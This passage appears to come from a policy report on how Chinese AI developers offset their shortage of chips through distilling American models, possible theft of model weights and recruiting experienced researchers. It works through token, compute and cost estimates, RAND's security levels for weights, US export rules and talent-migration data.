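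OpenAI and Anthropic have a lot to gain from their accusations, because they compete with the companies they accuse, and Chinese rivals often charge much less. RANE's *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of more distillation attacks* (2026) reports that Anthropic, in its June letter, also urged Congress to restrict China's access to American computing power and to clarify antitrust law so that American developers could share information about distillation. But Anthropic also had a reason to keep quiet, because at the time it was preparing to sell shares to the public, possibly at a valuation of $1 trillion. Jay Ritter, an expert on share offerings, told Osmonbekov (*Anthropic's Alibaba fight raises a trillion-dollar question for IPO*, 2026) that the allegations could make Anthropic look strategically important, but investors would probably worry more about whether it could protect its profits.

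The Reuters investigation relies less on the accusers, because its reporters reviewed more than 300 Chinese academic papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents. In a November 2024 paper, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University described selecting about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model, translating them with another OpenAI model and training a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model from Alibaba on the resulting 10,750 examples. In April 2025, Alibaba researchers described using OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-4o to produce training material in languages other than Chinese. In a February 2026 paper, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong and the food-delivery company Meituan described using GPT-4o to teach a smaller model how to divide programming work among several AI agents.

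These documents show that Chinese researchers distil American models and write openly about it. They don't confirm the volumes Anthropic reported, since 10,750 examples is far fewer than 16 million exchanges. Reuters found no government document telling companies to distil American models. The Chinese government encourages distillation in general, as a way to make small, cheap models for factories, and eight agencies included it in a manufacturing policy package in January 2026.

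### How much sixteen million exchanges would save

Anthropic did not give the length of the exchanges. Lambert assumes 10,000 to 25,000 tokens each, which for the February total gives:

16 million × 10,000 = 160 billion tokens

16 million × 25,000 = 400 billion tokens

He considers this enough to improve a model's post-training noticeably. Olmo 3's fine-tuning dataset had 20 billion tokens, and he thinks ten times as many would be reasonable. DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges come to at most 4 billion tokens, which he says would have had a negligible effect on its next model.

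The computing behind those tokens is modest. Generating text takes about two operations per parameter per token. Anthropic keeps Claude's size secret, but suppose it uses 100 billion parameters for each token, about as many as Kimi K3 reportedly does. At the upper end of Lambert's range, the teacher's work would then be:

2 × 100 billion × 400 billion = 8 × 10²² operations

That is about 2.4% of the computing used to train DeepSeek-V3, and roughly one six-thousandth of the estimate for Grok 4. If Claude were ten times larger, the amount would still be less than 0.2% of the Grok 4 estimate. A developer that collects these answers avoids very little computing in the narrow sense.

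Training a student model on a teacher's outputs takes little compute. At six operations per parameter per token, a model of V3's design would need about 8.9 × 10²² operations, or 2.7% of V3's original training. On 750 rented H100s, just under the November licence threshold, this would take about four days at V3's efficiency. Anthropic argues that large-scale distillation requires advanced chips and therefore strengthens the case for export controls. The whole project does require them, because the student needs pretraining beforehand and reinforcement learning afterwards, but the step in which it learns from the teacher needs few chips.

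The answers offer less of an advantage when measured in money. Moonshot set a price of $15 per million tokens for K3's output. At that price, 400 billion tokens would cost $6 million, slightly more than DeepSeek's widely quoted figure for V3's final training run. Claude's prices differ, and a developer using stolen payment details wouldn't pay them.

On the same assumptions, September's 190 million exchanges would contain between 1.9 and 4.75 trillion tokens, up to a third as many as V3's pretraining data. Most of these exchanges probably never served as example answers for training a student model. If a typical fine-tuning set has a million prompts, Alibaba's 151 million exchanges are far more than it could need for fine-tuning, even allowing for tasks that take dozens of exchanges.

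So the main saving must come from work the developer no longer has to do. A good answer from Claude reflects Anthropic's own pretraining and reinforcement learning, including experiments that failed. It also reflects the work of specialists in mathematics, medicine and finance, whom American developers pay to solve problems and write down their reasoning, often through companies such as Scale, Surge and Mercor. Beren describes this as distilling from humans, and says developers like his own company prefer to distil from models because it is vastly cheaper.

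China has no comparable industry, according to Kevin Xu, who visited most of the country's leading laboratories before writing about distillation in his newsletter, Interconnected. One team told his group that it had tried Chinese data vendors and found their work too poor to use. On this account, distillation replaces skilled labour and data at least as much as it replaces compute, and a developer cut off from American models could pay Chinese experts instead. Xu and Beren both expect such an industry to grow quickly if developers need it, and Xu thinks creating one would be far easier than building advanced lithography machines.

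Lambert puts more weight on compute. Developers can also produce synthetic data by running models on their own chips, so a developer that has money but can't buy more chips can get extra computing by paying for a rival's service. He thinks it is much easier to get access to a banned service than to smuggle in and set up tens of thousands of chips.

Xu expected independent companies such as DeepSeek and Moonshot to need distillation more than labs inside Alibaba or Xiaomi, which can use data from their parent companies' other businesses. Anthropic's later figures don't fit this expectation well, because they attribute more exchanges to Alibaba than to all the other developers combined. But heavy use doesn't prove that Alibaba depended on distillation, since it is bigger and richer than the independents and may have used Claude simply for convenience.

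### A measured gain

*Benchmarking Distilled Language Models* (Wani, Page and colleagues, 2026) compared two small models with versions distilled from DeepSeek's R1 series. Both distilled models had 8 billion parameters. The tests were GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, and AIME 2024, a set of problems from a mathematics competition.

| Student | GPQA, ordinary version | GPQA, distilled | AIME, ordinary version | AIME, distilled |
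|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 30.4% | 49.0% | 10.0% | 50.4% |
| Qwen3 8B | 62.0% | 61.1% | 76.0% | 86.0% |

The Llama student closed 58% of the gap to its teacher in mathematics and 45% in science. The Qwen student improved by ten points in mathematics and not at all in science. The ordinary Qwen model was already good at reasoning, so the teacher's examples added less. This suggests that weak students gain much more than strong ones, although two pairs of models are a small sample.

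DeepSeek's results probably overstate what an outsider could achieve by distilling into a large model. DeepSeek distilled its own teacher and had the complete reasoning behind every answer, whereas American providers try to hide their models' reasoning. Its students were also far smaller than the teacher. A Chinese flagship model that is already close to Claude in capability gains less from distilling it.

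Wani and colleagues at Lenovo conclude that creating a distilled 8-billion-parameter model is over 2,000 times more compute-efficient than training the ordinary version. They compare 1.73 × 10²⁴ operations for pretraining Qwen3 8B with 8.5 × 10²⁰ for distillation, which includes generating the teacher's answers. But DeepSeek started with a Qwen3 model that Alibaba had already pretrained. When that pretraining is counted, the distilled model took 0.05% more computing than the ordinary one, excluding the computing used to train the teacher.

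The estimate of the distillation step also assumes an average of only 750 tokens per example. At 10,000 tokens, the step would take about 13 times as much compute, which is still less than 1% of the compute for pretraining the student. Using distillation to improve an open-weight model that someone else has pretrained therefore takes very little compute. A developer that wants a larger or better student than the published ones has to do the pretraining itself and loses the 2,000-fold saving.

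### How much distillation explains

A US official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap with American ones. Two people familiar with the Chinese developers disagreed, saying it was one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Anthropic makes the slightly weaker claim that Chinese progress depends "in significant part" on capabilities taken from American models. It also says its research found large gains from fewer exchanges than the Chinese developers collected, but it has not published the measurements.

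In February, Lambert thought the benefit of distillation varied widely. A developer entering a field where it has no training system of its own can improve very quickly by training on answers from a rival's model. In other fields, those answers may not help, and researchers have often seen a student model get worse after learning from a particular teacher model. Lambert did not think distillation was crucial to what the Chinese laboratories could do.

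Later in 2026 he argued that the effect was shrinking. When developers did little reinforcement learning, supervised fine-tuning supplied most of the improvement after pretraining, and a better teacher made a large difference. Reinforcement learning now supplies more of that improvement. The strongest model also often isn't the best teacher. Teams building open reasoning datasets have struggled to get better results by switching to stronger teachers, and sometimes a smaller model works best. If he is right, a developer might do nearly as well with an open-weight teacher, and blocking access to Claude would achieve less.

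Lambert and Beren have both been involved in distillation and are better placed than most to know how it works, but they are not neutral. Beren's company trains on other models' outputs, and Lambert has worked on open models trained the same way. But the arithmetic supports their point that distillation doesn't explain how Moonshot pretrained a model with 2.8 trillion parameters, or how DeepSeek got V3's performance from so little computing. The official's claim is more plausible for the skills that the campaigns targeted, such as coding and tool use, where American developers had a lead and a few million good examples could pass on much of that lead.

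Nobody has published an experiment that trains the same large model with and without a foreign model's answers, which would settle how much distillation helps. Blocked access to foreign models may offer an indirect test. In The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), an unnamed person says better safeguards against distillation are partly responsible for a delay to Zhipu's next flagship model.

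People also disagree about whether a distilled model can overtake its teacher. Xu thinks it can't, and has suggested that a country wanting to keep its competitor behind might benefit from letting some distillation continue. Lambert cites Anthropic's mid-sized Claude Sonnet as a counterexample. Sonnet was at one point ahead of the larger Opus, and he believes this was largely because Anthropic had distilled it well from Opus. There is no obvious reason why further reinforcement learning after distillation couldn't take a student model past its teacher's level.

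### Defences, sanctions and the case for permission

Providers look for suspicious patterns across accounts, block or check the customers involved, and conceal their models' reasoning. These defences have mixed success. Toner (2026) told a Senate committee that companies must balance preventing misuse against keeping their products easy to use.

Model developers have limited legal recourse against distillation, which is not in itself illegal. OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms of service restrict the use of their models' outputs to build competing systems, but these terms are hard to enforce against a company in China that signed up under a false name. Export controls don't apply either. Kevin Wolf, who used to run export administration at the Commerce Department, told Fortune that "querying it through an API is not exporting the model". An API is the connection a customer's software uses to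 send requests to a model.

On 22 April 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act. According to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*, the bill would require official assessments of these campaigns, create a public list of the organisations responsible and authorise sanctions against them. The next day Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, issued a memo accusing foreign entities, mainly in China, of extracting American capabilities on an industrial scale. He promised to share information with American developers, help them coordinate their defences and look for ways to hold the foreign companies accountable. Defense One (2026) noted that he did not name any of the companies.

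Kratsios accepted that much distillation is legitimate. According to the Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026), he also conceded that the resulting models don't match the full capabilities of American ones, but said that their makers can sell them for less. His other main complaint, which Anthropic shares, was that distillers can remove the safeguards built into the original model. A student model trained on Claude's answers to coding problems doesn't automatically learn to refuse the requests that Claude would refuse.

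OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had already begun sharing information through an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum. An analyst told the Associated Press that such sharing could help (O'Brien, *Trump administration vows crackdown on Chinese companies exploiting AI models*). The analyst also said it was hard to tell how far the House bill would go, because Trump might not want to upset Xi Jinping before a planned visit to Beijing.

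The administration toughened its language over the summer. On 23 July Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wrote that sanctions and Entity List designations would be "on the table" for covert, industrial-scale campaigns that amounted to theft. In September US authorities publicly accused Chinese companies of such campaigns. Adding a company to the Entity List would restrict what it can buy from American suppliers, but wouldn't stop it from querying a model under a false name. Chinese developers also have less to lose from a listing because they already need a licence for advanced chips.

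The technology analyst Ben Thompson, quoted in Willison (2026), *Who's Afraid of Chinese Models?*, calls for a U.S. law that would explicitly make collecting training data fair use and bar terms of service that forbid distillation, "for U.S. companies at a minimum". He thinks stopping distillation is nearly impossible because it consists of ordinary queries. His law would protect AI companies from copyright claims over their training material, and in return others could train on their models' outputs.

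One objection is that developers would have less reason to spend billions of dollars on a leading model if competitors could copy its best skills for a few million. Thompson's law might also lead developers to keep their strongest models to themselves, as Anthropic has done with Mythos. Anthropic reports no distillation attempts against Mythos Preview or Mythos 5, neither of which it offers to the general public. How much copying would cut into developers' revenue depends on how much a student model gains from distillation, and Lambert and the US government disagree about that.

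Thompson's proposal appeals more immediately to American developers of open-weight models. A company that respects the existing terms can't train a competing model on Claude's answers, while its Chinese rivals allegedly train on millions of them. If the terms can't stop the Chinese companies, they mainly hold back the American companies that obey them.

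## Whether stolen model weights replace missing compute

Stealing a rival's model weights gives a developer the model itself, while distillation provides only samples of its output. Theft replaces more compute in one step than any other method. But it saves the developer only one training run, and the developer still needs chips for everything it does with the model afterwards.

### What a thief gains

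A model's weights are the product of the compute, data and research that went into it. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Newer models, such as xAI's Grok 4, take far more compute to train. A thief with a copy of Grok 4's weights could skip the training run and the experiments that led up to it.

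The thief could also use the stolen model to train its own models. It could see the probability of every token and the reasoning that American providers hide from customers, and no provider could cut off its access. It would have to generate the answers on its own chips, whereas a developer that distils through a rival's service uses the rival's chips, but this would take little compute. At the speed DeepSeek reported for its own service in early 2025, 750 chips could generate 400 billion tokens in about six days. That is the upper estimate for all the exchanges with Claude that Anthropic reported in February 2026.

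The new owner of a stolen model could also train it further, either to specialise it or to stop it refusing requests. A thousand Ascend chips may be enough for this, judging by the Huawei-led team's post-training of a DeepSeek model.

### What the weights leave out

According to RAND, anyone who has the weights needs only computing power for inference and the architecture, the structure that the weights fit into, to run the model. The architecture is unlikely to delay a thief for long, because many employees have to know it, an engineer can memorise it, and a thief may be able to work it out from the weights. Software could cause a longer delay. Google builds its models to run on its own TPU chips, so a thief would have to write new code to run one well on Huawei's Ascend chips.

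The training method is harder to recover. The weights reveal how large each layer is, but not how the developer chose its data, which tasks it used for reinforcement learning or which experiments failed. Another RAND report, *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), explains that this knowledge is usually spread across code, documents, messages and people's heads. It also warns that a short conversation or a few lines of code can give some of it away, so a thief who reaches the weights may well learn part of the method too.

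The thief also lacks the successor model. To train one from scratch, it would need the chips it was short of, while the victim still has its own chips and research staff. Soviet engineers who copied IBM's designs had a similar problem. A spy with lasting access could get around this by taking each new version as it appeared, but the spy's discovery could end the supply.

### The chips needed for one copy

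A chip can use weights quickly only if they are in its memory, so the size of the model sets a minimum number of chips. A parameter stored in 8 bits takes up one byte. A model with a trillion parameters therefore fills 1,000 gigabytes, and an Nvidia H100 or H800 holds 80:

1,000 ÷ 80 = 12.5, so at least 13 chips

Thirteen chips leave only 40 gigabytes for the key-value cache. Servers usually hold eight chips, so a thief would probably use two servers, or 16 chips. The chips would cost roughly half a million dollars at $30,000 to $40,000 each.

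Fewer chips are enough if each has more memory. Seven of Huawei's Ascend 950DTs could hold the same model. Seven H100s could also hold it at 4-bit precision, though this can make a model slightly less accurate. Kimi K3, a larger model with 2.8 trillion parameters, would fill at least 35 H100s at 8-bit precision, and Moonshot recommends 64 linked chips. Export controls can't realistically keep a government from getting this many chips.

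Such a small installation gets much less work out of each chip than a large service does, especially with a mixture-of-experts model. Aleph Alpha's *DeepSeek Inference Theoretical Model* (2025) explains why. To write one token for one user, V3 must read 37 billion parameters from memory, or 37 gigabytes at 8 bits. A second user's token may need different experts, so serving two users together saves little. Serving users together saves much memory reading only when there are enough of them to use nearly all the experts at once. With 2,000 simultaneous users, the chips read at most the full 671 gigabytes for 2,000 tokens, or about 0.34 gigabytes per token, less than a hundredth of what a single user's token needs.

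### Serving a country

DeepSeek published unusually detailed figures for its service over 24 hours on 27 and 28 February 2025. Atlas Cloud's *Cross-Node Expert Parallelism*, a cloud company's repost of the disclosure, gives an average of 226.75 servers with eight H800s each. They wrote 168 billion tokens:

226.75 × 8 = 1,814 chips

168 billion ÷ 1,814 ≈ 93 million tokens per chip per day

93 million ÷ 86,400 seconds ≈ 1,070 tokens per chip per second

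The same chips also handled 608 billion tokens of input, although Analytics Vidhya's *DeepSeek #OpenSourceWeek Day 6* (2025) notes that 56% were already cached. At DeepSeek's assumed rent of $2 per chip-hour, the day cost $87,072, or about 52 cents per million tokens written. A year earlier, RAND had put the cost of inference at up to $5 per million tokens.

An independent test makes DeepSeek's figures look plausible. LMSYS's *Deploying DeepSeek with PD Disaggregation and Large-Scale Expert Parallelism* (2025) ran DeepSeek's model on 96 H100s. Each eight-chip server could process 52,300 input tokens or generate 22,300 output tokens a second. At those speeds, DeepSeek's daily workload would need about 1,170 chips running constantly. DeepSeek used more chips on average, but its demand varied during the day, and it moved some chips to research and training when demand was low at night.

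The table applies DeepSeek's rate to other fleets. It assumes that a chat user receives ten 500-token answers a day. It also assumes that an AI agent, a model that works through a long task by itself, writes continuously at 21 tokens a second, about the speed DeepSeek's users got.

| H800 chips | Tokens written per day | Chat users | Agents working nonstop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 750 | 69 billion | 14 million | 38,000 |
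| 1,814 (DeepSeek's average) | 168 billion | 34 million | 93,000 |
| 10,000 | 930 billion | 190 million | 510,000 |
| 100,000 | 9.3 trillion | 1.9 billion | 5.1 million |

These are historical figures for a model that uses 37 billion parameters per token. A stolen model as large as Kimi K3, which reportedly uses 104 billion, would support about a third as many users and agents. Better software and newer chips raise the numbers. According to SemiAnalysis' *Running DeepSeek R1 on H100*, a benchmark page with tests from February 2026, the best setup can change between visits to the page. Agents tend to read much more than they write, so the last column is probably too high for work on large collections of code or documents.

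### Longer reasoning

The chat users in the table get short answers. Reasoning models write out many intermediate steps before answering, and they often do better on hard problems when they write more. If each answer took 10,000 tokens instead of 500, 10,000 chips would support about 9 million users, down from 190 million. Longer texts also fill more memory with cached tokens, so each chip can serve fewer people at once.

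The weights account for less of a model's performance than they used to. A developer's best test results may depend on a great deal of computing per question, which a thief with few chips can't provide to every user but can provide for a small number of important questions. Sixteen chips running at a tenth of DeepSeek's efficiency, because they have few users, would still generate about 150 million tokens a day, enough for 150 problems at a million tokens each.

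### Which uses need a large fleet

Some users may need to run only a few copies of a model. Examples include an intelligence agency translating intercepted documents, a cyber unit searching a particular program for flaws, and a weapons laboratory consulting the model on a few dozen problems a day. Stolen weights could replace nearly all the compute these users lack, because they need little beyond what training the model would require.

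A national economy is a different matter. If 100 million office workers each had one agent running during the same working hours, at about 50 agents per chip they would need:

100 million ÷ 50 = 2 million chips

That is more than the 1.5 million Ascend chips that Epoch AI expected Huawei to make in 2026. A model the size of Kimi K3 would need nearly 6 million H800s, whether or not the weights were free.

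Running automated AI researchers takes fewer chips than testing their ideas. At DeepSeek's rate, 10,000 agents working nonstop would need about 200 chips. But if each agent also kept one experiment running on eight chips, enough for about half of the innovations Barnett studied, the experiments would need another 80,000. Some ideas need much larger tests. If compute and research labour are complements, as one of Whitfill and Wu's two estimates implies, a thief short of chips would soon have more researchers than it could use.

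### How long the advantage lasts

One way to value stolen weights is to estimate how long the developer that obtains them would have needed to build an equally good model. Suppose the developer has enough compute for a training run of 10²⁵ operations, about the size of Huawei's run for Pangu Ultra, and wants to match a model that took 5 × 10²⁶, the estimate for Grok 4. That model took 50 times as much compute as the developer has. If better methods triple the developer's training efficiency every year, it reaches that level in ln 50 / ln 3 ≈ 3.6 years.

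If the developer also doubles its supply of chips every year, it catches up in about 2.2 years. On these assumptions, theft saves two to four years, a long time in AI. A developer already close to the leader would save much less.

A developer that steals a model's weights could lose its lead over other followers if any of them publishes a model that is just as good. Meta's first LLaMA model leaked in March 2023, and Meta published the weights of a better one that July. After that, the leaked copy offered little that people could not download legally.

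How much a stolen model's age matters depends on the task. A model that translates documents well will still do so in three years, but one used to break into networks loses its value faster if defenders have its successor and use it to find and fix the flaws it would exploit first.

### Why steal what others give away

Open-weight models save as much training compute as stolen ones, without the risk. A Chinese company can run Kimi K3 openly, get help from other users and sell services based on it. DeepSeek publishes software for running its models on Ascend chips. A company that sold access to a stolen model would risk sanctions and lawsuits, and the model's characteristic phrasing might reveal the theft.

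Stealing a model's weights gains the thief only the difference in capability between the best secret model and the best freely available one. For most companies, that is unlikely to justify the risk, and Chinese developers can already narrow the difference through distillation. A military or intelligence agency worries less about lawsuits and may care a lot about a small advantage. The incentive to steal grows when American developers keep their strongest models from the public, as Anthropic has done with Mythos, because nobody can distil those models through an ordinary account.

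### The public record

RAND counts one clear case, and arguably a second, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked. The clear case is LLaMA, which Meta had been giving to approved researchers. In the second, the French developer Mistral confirmed in January 2024 that a model approaching GPT-4's performance had leaked. Neither leak is known to have been an operation by a foreign state.

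As of late 2026, there seems to be no publicly confirmed case of a foreign government stealing a leading developer's secret weights. This is weak evidence that no such theft has happened, because many of the national-security experts RAND consulted said that the vast majority of attacks they knew of by the best-equipped states had never become public.

The main prosecution is that of Linwei Ding, a Google software engineer who began copying confidential files to a personal account in May 2022. Prosecutors showed the jury more than 2,000 pages. The Indian Express' *Ex-Google engineer convicted in US for stealing AI secrets for Chinese company* (2026) says the pages covered Google's TPU chips, its systems built from graphics processors, its networking hardware and the software that makes thousands of chips work together. None of the published descriptions mentions model weights.

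Ding had meanwhile founded a company in China called Zhisuan. In a document quoted in Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup*, Zhisuan wrote of Google's ten-thousand-chip platform that "we just need to replicate and upgrade it". Files like these could help someone design chips and connect them efficiently. They can't replace chips, although they might help China get more from the ones it makes.

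In January 2026 the jury convicted Ding on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. On 20 August the judge threw out the espionage counts because prosecutors had not proved that Ding knew or intended that his actions would benefit the Chinese government (Reuters, *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*, 2026). Ding got one day less than a year in prison for the trade-secret counts, according to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*. The standard range was zero to six months. In October the US government imposed sanctions on five Chinese entities linked to him, according to *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft* (Hess, 2026). Ding is appealing his conviction (MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*).

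### RAND's security levels

RAND interviewed 32 experts, including 14 staff of leading AI companies, and defined five security levels by the attackers that each should probably stop.

| Level | Attackers it should probably stop |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and hackers who try many targets at random |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate or untargeted effort |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies and disgruntled employees |
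| SL4 | Most standard operations by the leading state hacking groups and intelligence agencies |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states |

SL3 is the first level designed to stop an insider like Ding. It calls for giving fewer people access to the weights and making the software they use harder to copy from. SL4 adds hardware that limits how fast data can leave the system. A link limited to one megabyte a second would need more than 11 days to carry a trillion-parameter model. Such a limit doesn't protect the architecture, because an engineer can remember it.

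The levels are estimates, not guarantees. The experts agreed fairly well about what weaker attackers could do, but much less about what states could do. The requirements for the top level are also still unsettled. *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, the first version of a detailed standard for data centres, appeared only in May 2026.

Developers don't say publicly which of these levels they meet, according to a speaker in *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI. She said that researchers sometimes still kept weights on their laptops, though she expected this to become rarer. RAND's description of SL2 calls for keeping weights only on servers, so a developer that allows this falls short even of SL2 in that respect. AI companies' safety policies tie stronger models to stronger security, but RAND found in 2024 that these policies had not yet set out concrete plans for security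 measures.

### The repeal of the US control on weights

American rules briefly controlled the export of model weights. BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), the AI Diffusion Rule, created a separate entry for them, ECCN 4E091. According to JD Supra, a legal publishing site, the rule required a licence to export a closed model's weights to any country if the developer had used at least 10²⁶ operations to train the model. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4's training used about five times that many operations, and DeepSeek-V3's one-thirtieth as many.

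Open-weight models were exempt. The trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg notes that the exemption also covered closed models less powerful than the best open ones, however much compute their developers had used. BIS evidently saw little point in restricting a closed model when buyers could download a more powerful open one.

Companies were supposed to start complying with the AI Diffusion Rule on 15 May 2025, with a later date for some provisions, according to GAO, the audit office of the US Congress. But Akin Gump's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance* reports that the head of BIS told his enforcement staff that month not to apply the rule, including 4E091. The November 2026 rule on remote access then removed 4E091 and, according to Holland & Knight, a related provision on weights produced abroad. BIS's press release (2026) announcing the new rule discusses remote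 access to chips and doesn't mention weights.

The repeal makes little difference to theft, because thieves don't apply for export licences and stealing trade secrets is still a crime. It matters more for lawful transfers, because the 2025 rule would have let American developers store their most advanced weights abroad only under strict security conditions. Without 4E091, developers have more freedom to decide how well to protect a copy in a foreign data centre. RAND considers it critical to keep all copies on a small number of closely monitored systems. That becomes harder as developers serve customers from data centres in more countries.

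## Recruiting people who know how

A thief who copies a model's weights still doesn't know how to train the next one. Much of that knowledge is in people's heads, and hiring those people is usually legal as long as they don't bring confidential files or reveal trade secrets. California, home to most of the leading American AI laboratories, doesn't enforce contracts that forbid employees from joining a competitor.

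### What a recruit knows

Research papers mostly describe methods that worked, and those methods don't always work for other laboratories. In *Nathan Lambert Reflects on China's AI Labs*, Lambert tells Shao that Chinese laboratories test the methods DeepSeek publishes and sometimes find that they don't improve their own models. An experienced recruit may know why a method failed and which others aren't worth trying.

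Suppose a laboratory has 20 ideas, and testing each takes 1% of the computing used for DeepSeek-V3's final training run, or about 28,000 chip-hours. A recruit who already knows that 15 of them fail gives the laboratory a one-time saving of 420,000 chip-hours, which is eight or nine days' work for DeepSeek's 2,048 chips.

Recruits may also know how to keep a large cluster running. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on up to 16,384 H100s and had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, about one every three hours. Its engineers still kept the cluster doing useful work more than 90% of the time. A team that managed only 60% would need one and a half times as many chips to finish on the same date, so it has much more to gain from such recruits than a team already at 90%.

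Engineers in a chip plant know how to tune a process with hundreds of steps, where small errors in temperature, timing or gas flow can ruin an advanced chip. In the earlier yield example, 35% of dies the size of the Ascend 950's would work. If experienced engineers halved the density of defects, 59% would work, and the plant would get 1.7 times as many working chips from the same wafers. Chip engineers can therefore increase the supply of chips, while model researchers can only get more out of the chips their employer has.

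### Who wrote DeepSeek's papers

In June 2026 Emerson Johnston and Amy Zegart of the Hoover Institution, a think tank at Stanford University, updated their study of DeepSeek's researchers. It covers 356 researchers credited on the company's seven main papers, up to V4. Johnston and Zegart found recorded affiliations for 271, of whom 145 (53.5%) had only ever been affiliated with Chinese institutions. Another 80 (about 30%) had been affiliated with an American institution at some point, and most of those 80 now work in China.

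These figures count affiliations, not degrees, and an affiliation can be brief. In the first version of *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation*, Zegart and Johnston found that 63% of the contributors with American ties had spent just one year in the United States. This helps reconcile the study with The Economist's claim that none of the core contributors to DeepSeek's R1 had a foreign degree.

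International experience seems to be more common among the most frequent and most cited authors. Thirty-one people appear on all seven papers, and only ten have a purely Chinese record, a smaller share than among all the authors. The 80 authors with American affiliations are also the most cited group. But senior researchers have had more time to go abroad and to collect citations, so this doesn't show that going abroad made them better.

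DeepSeek evidently didn't need a staff trained mainly in America. The study can't show how much the minority with American experience taught the others.

### Where leading researchers work

The most common way to track leading AI researchers is to look at who presents papers at NeurIPS, a large and selective AI conference. The think tank MacroPolo did this for 2019 and 2022, and The Economist applied the same method to 600 papers from 2025. The 2019 and 2022 figures below come from *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (Sheehan and Zhuang, 2025).

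| NeurIPS authors | First degree in China | Working in the US | Working in China |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 29% | 59% | 11% |
| 2022 | Nearly half | 42% | 28% |
| 2025 | About half | 32% | 37% |

A separate ranking by Carnegie China also puts China ahead, according to *China overtakes the US in elite AI talent, Carnegie China finds* (Stan, 2026).

Most of the change comes from people who never left. Nearly 70% of the 2025 authors with a first degree from China were still in China, more than double the share in 2019, according to City AM's *China overtakes UK in AI talent race* (2026). Researchers who had already settled in America mostly stayed. Sheehan and Zhuang tracked 100 Chinese researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019 and found that 87 still did, while ten had moved to China and three to other countries. More recent graduates may be more willing to return. The Economist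 found that 28% of Chinese authors with foreign graduate degrees had returned by 2025, up from 12% in 2019.

Counting the researchers who publish at NeurIPS is a flawed way to measure who can build a leading model. Chinese academics often need conference papers to win promotion, while OpenAI, Anthropic and Google publish less of their most valuable work. The researchers who know most about training the strongest American models are therefore among the most likely to be missing from the count.

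### From American laboratories to Chinese companies

These averages can understate how much one person's move matters. Yang Zhilin, one of Sheehan and Zhuang's ten returnees, earned his doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University and founded Moonshot in 2023. Chinese companies have since hired several people directly from leading American laboratories.

| Researcher | From | To | When |
|---|---|---|---|
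| Wu Yonghui | Google DeepMind, research vice president | ByteDance, head of research at its Seed unit | Early 2025 |
| Yao Shunyu | OpenAI | Tencent, chief AI scientist | Left OpenAI in September 2025 |
| Hao Zhou | Google DeepMind | Alibaba, Qwen models | Reported by June 2026 |
| Tian Yonglong | OpenAI | Tencent, models that handle images and text | Reported by September 2026 |

NDTV's *Ex-OpenAI Researcher Yao Shunyu Joins Tencent to Lead China's AGI Push* (2026) describes the moves of Wu and Zhou, and The Standard's *Former OpenAI technical researcher Tian Yonglong joins Tencent's LLM team* describes those of Yao and Tian. On 9 September 2026, TechNode's *Former OpenAI researcher Yonglong Tian named Tencent Hunyuan multimodal head* relayed a report that Tencent had put Tian in charge of its multimodal models. Yao runs Tencent's language-model and AI infrastructure departments, so he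 can apply what he learned at OpenAI to both the models and the systems that train them.

None of the reports identifies the methods these researchers brought with them. Some of their experience may not fit a company with fewer chips, because a researcher from OpenAI knows what works at OpenAI's scale. At a company event in Beijing in June 2026, Yao suggested that China's advantage might lie in smaller, more efficient models that handle everyday tasks reliably.

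A recruit's knowledge can spread quickly because Chinese companies also poach from each other. Nearly 70 technical specialists left ByteDance's Seed unit in a year, and about 30 of them joined Tencent, according to ChinaTechNews' *Senior AI Talent Leaves China's Tech Giants in Wave of 100-Plus Moves* (2026). These moves make it hard for any one company to keep a method to itself, though they don't add to what Chinese companies collectively know.

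### Chip engineers from Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands

The best-known recruit in Chinese chipmaking is Liang Mong-song, a former research director at TSMC who later worked for Samsung. He became co-chief executive of SMIC in October 2017, when its most advanced process was 28-nanometre. SMIC needed to master FinFETs, transistors with a raised fin that reduces current leakage. Both of Liang's former employers already made them. SMIC began mass-producing 14-nanometre FinFET chips in 2019.

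In a letter threatening to resign in December 2020, Liang wrote that he and his team of more than 2,000 engineers had gone from 28 to 7 nanometres in about three years. He was in a boardroom dispute and had reason to stress his own importance, but SMIC's later 7-nanometre chips support the technical claim. He also wrote that work on the next generations was waiting for extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines, which SMIC never got.

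In December 2025 South Korean prosecutors charged ten people, including a former Samsung executive, over the transfer of Samsung's DRAM technology to the Chinese memory maker CXMT. DRAM is the ordinary computer memory that manufacturers stack to make HBM. The prosecutors alleged that an engineer who moved to CXMT had copied out hundreds of production steps by hand, and that this helped CXMT become the first Chinese company to mass-produce the generation of DRAM involved, in 2023.

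Recruits have also worked on the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machine that China lacks, which only the Dutch company ASML supplies commercially. That same month Reuters, citing unnamed sources, reported that a team including former ASML engineers had built a prototype in Shenzhen. It produced extreme-ultraviolet light but had not yet made a working chip. The government's target for working chips was 2028, though people close to the project thought 2030 more realistic. Even engineers who had built such machines before could not quickly replace ASML's specialised suppliers, particularly those making optics.

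### The rule on US persons

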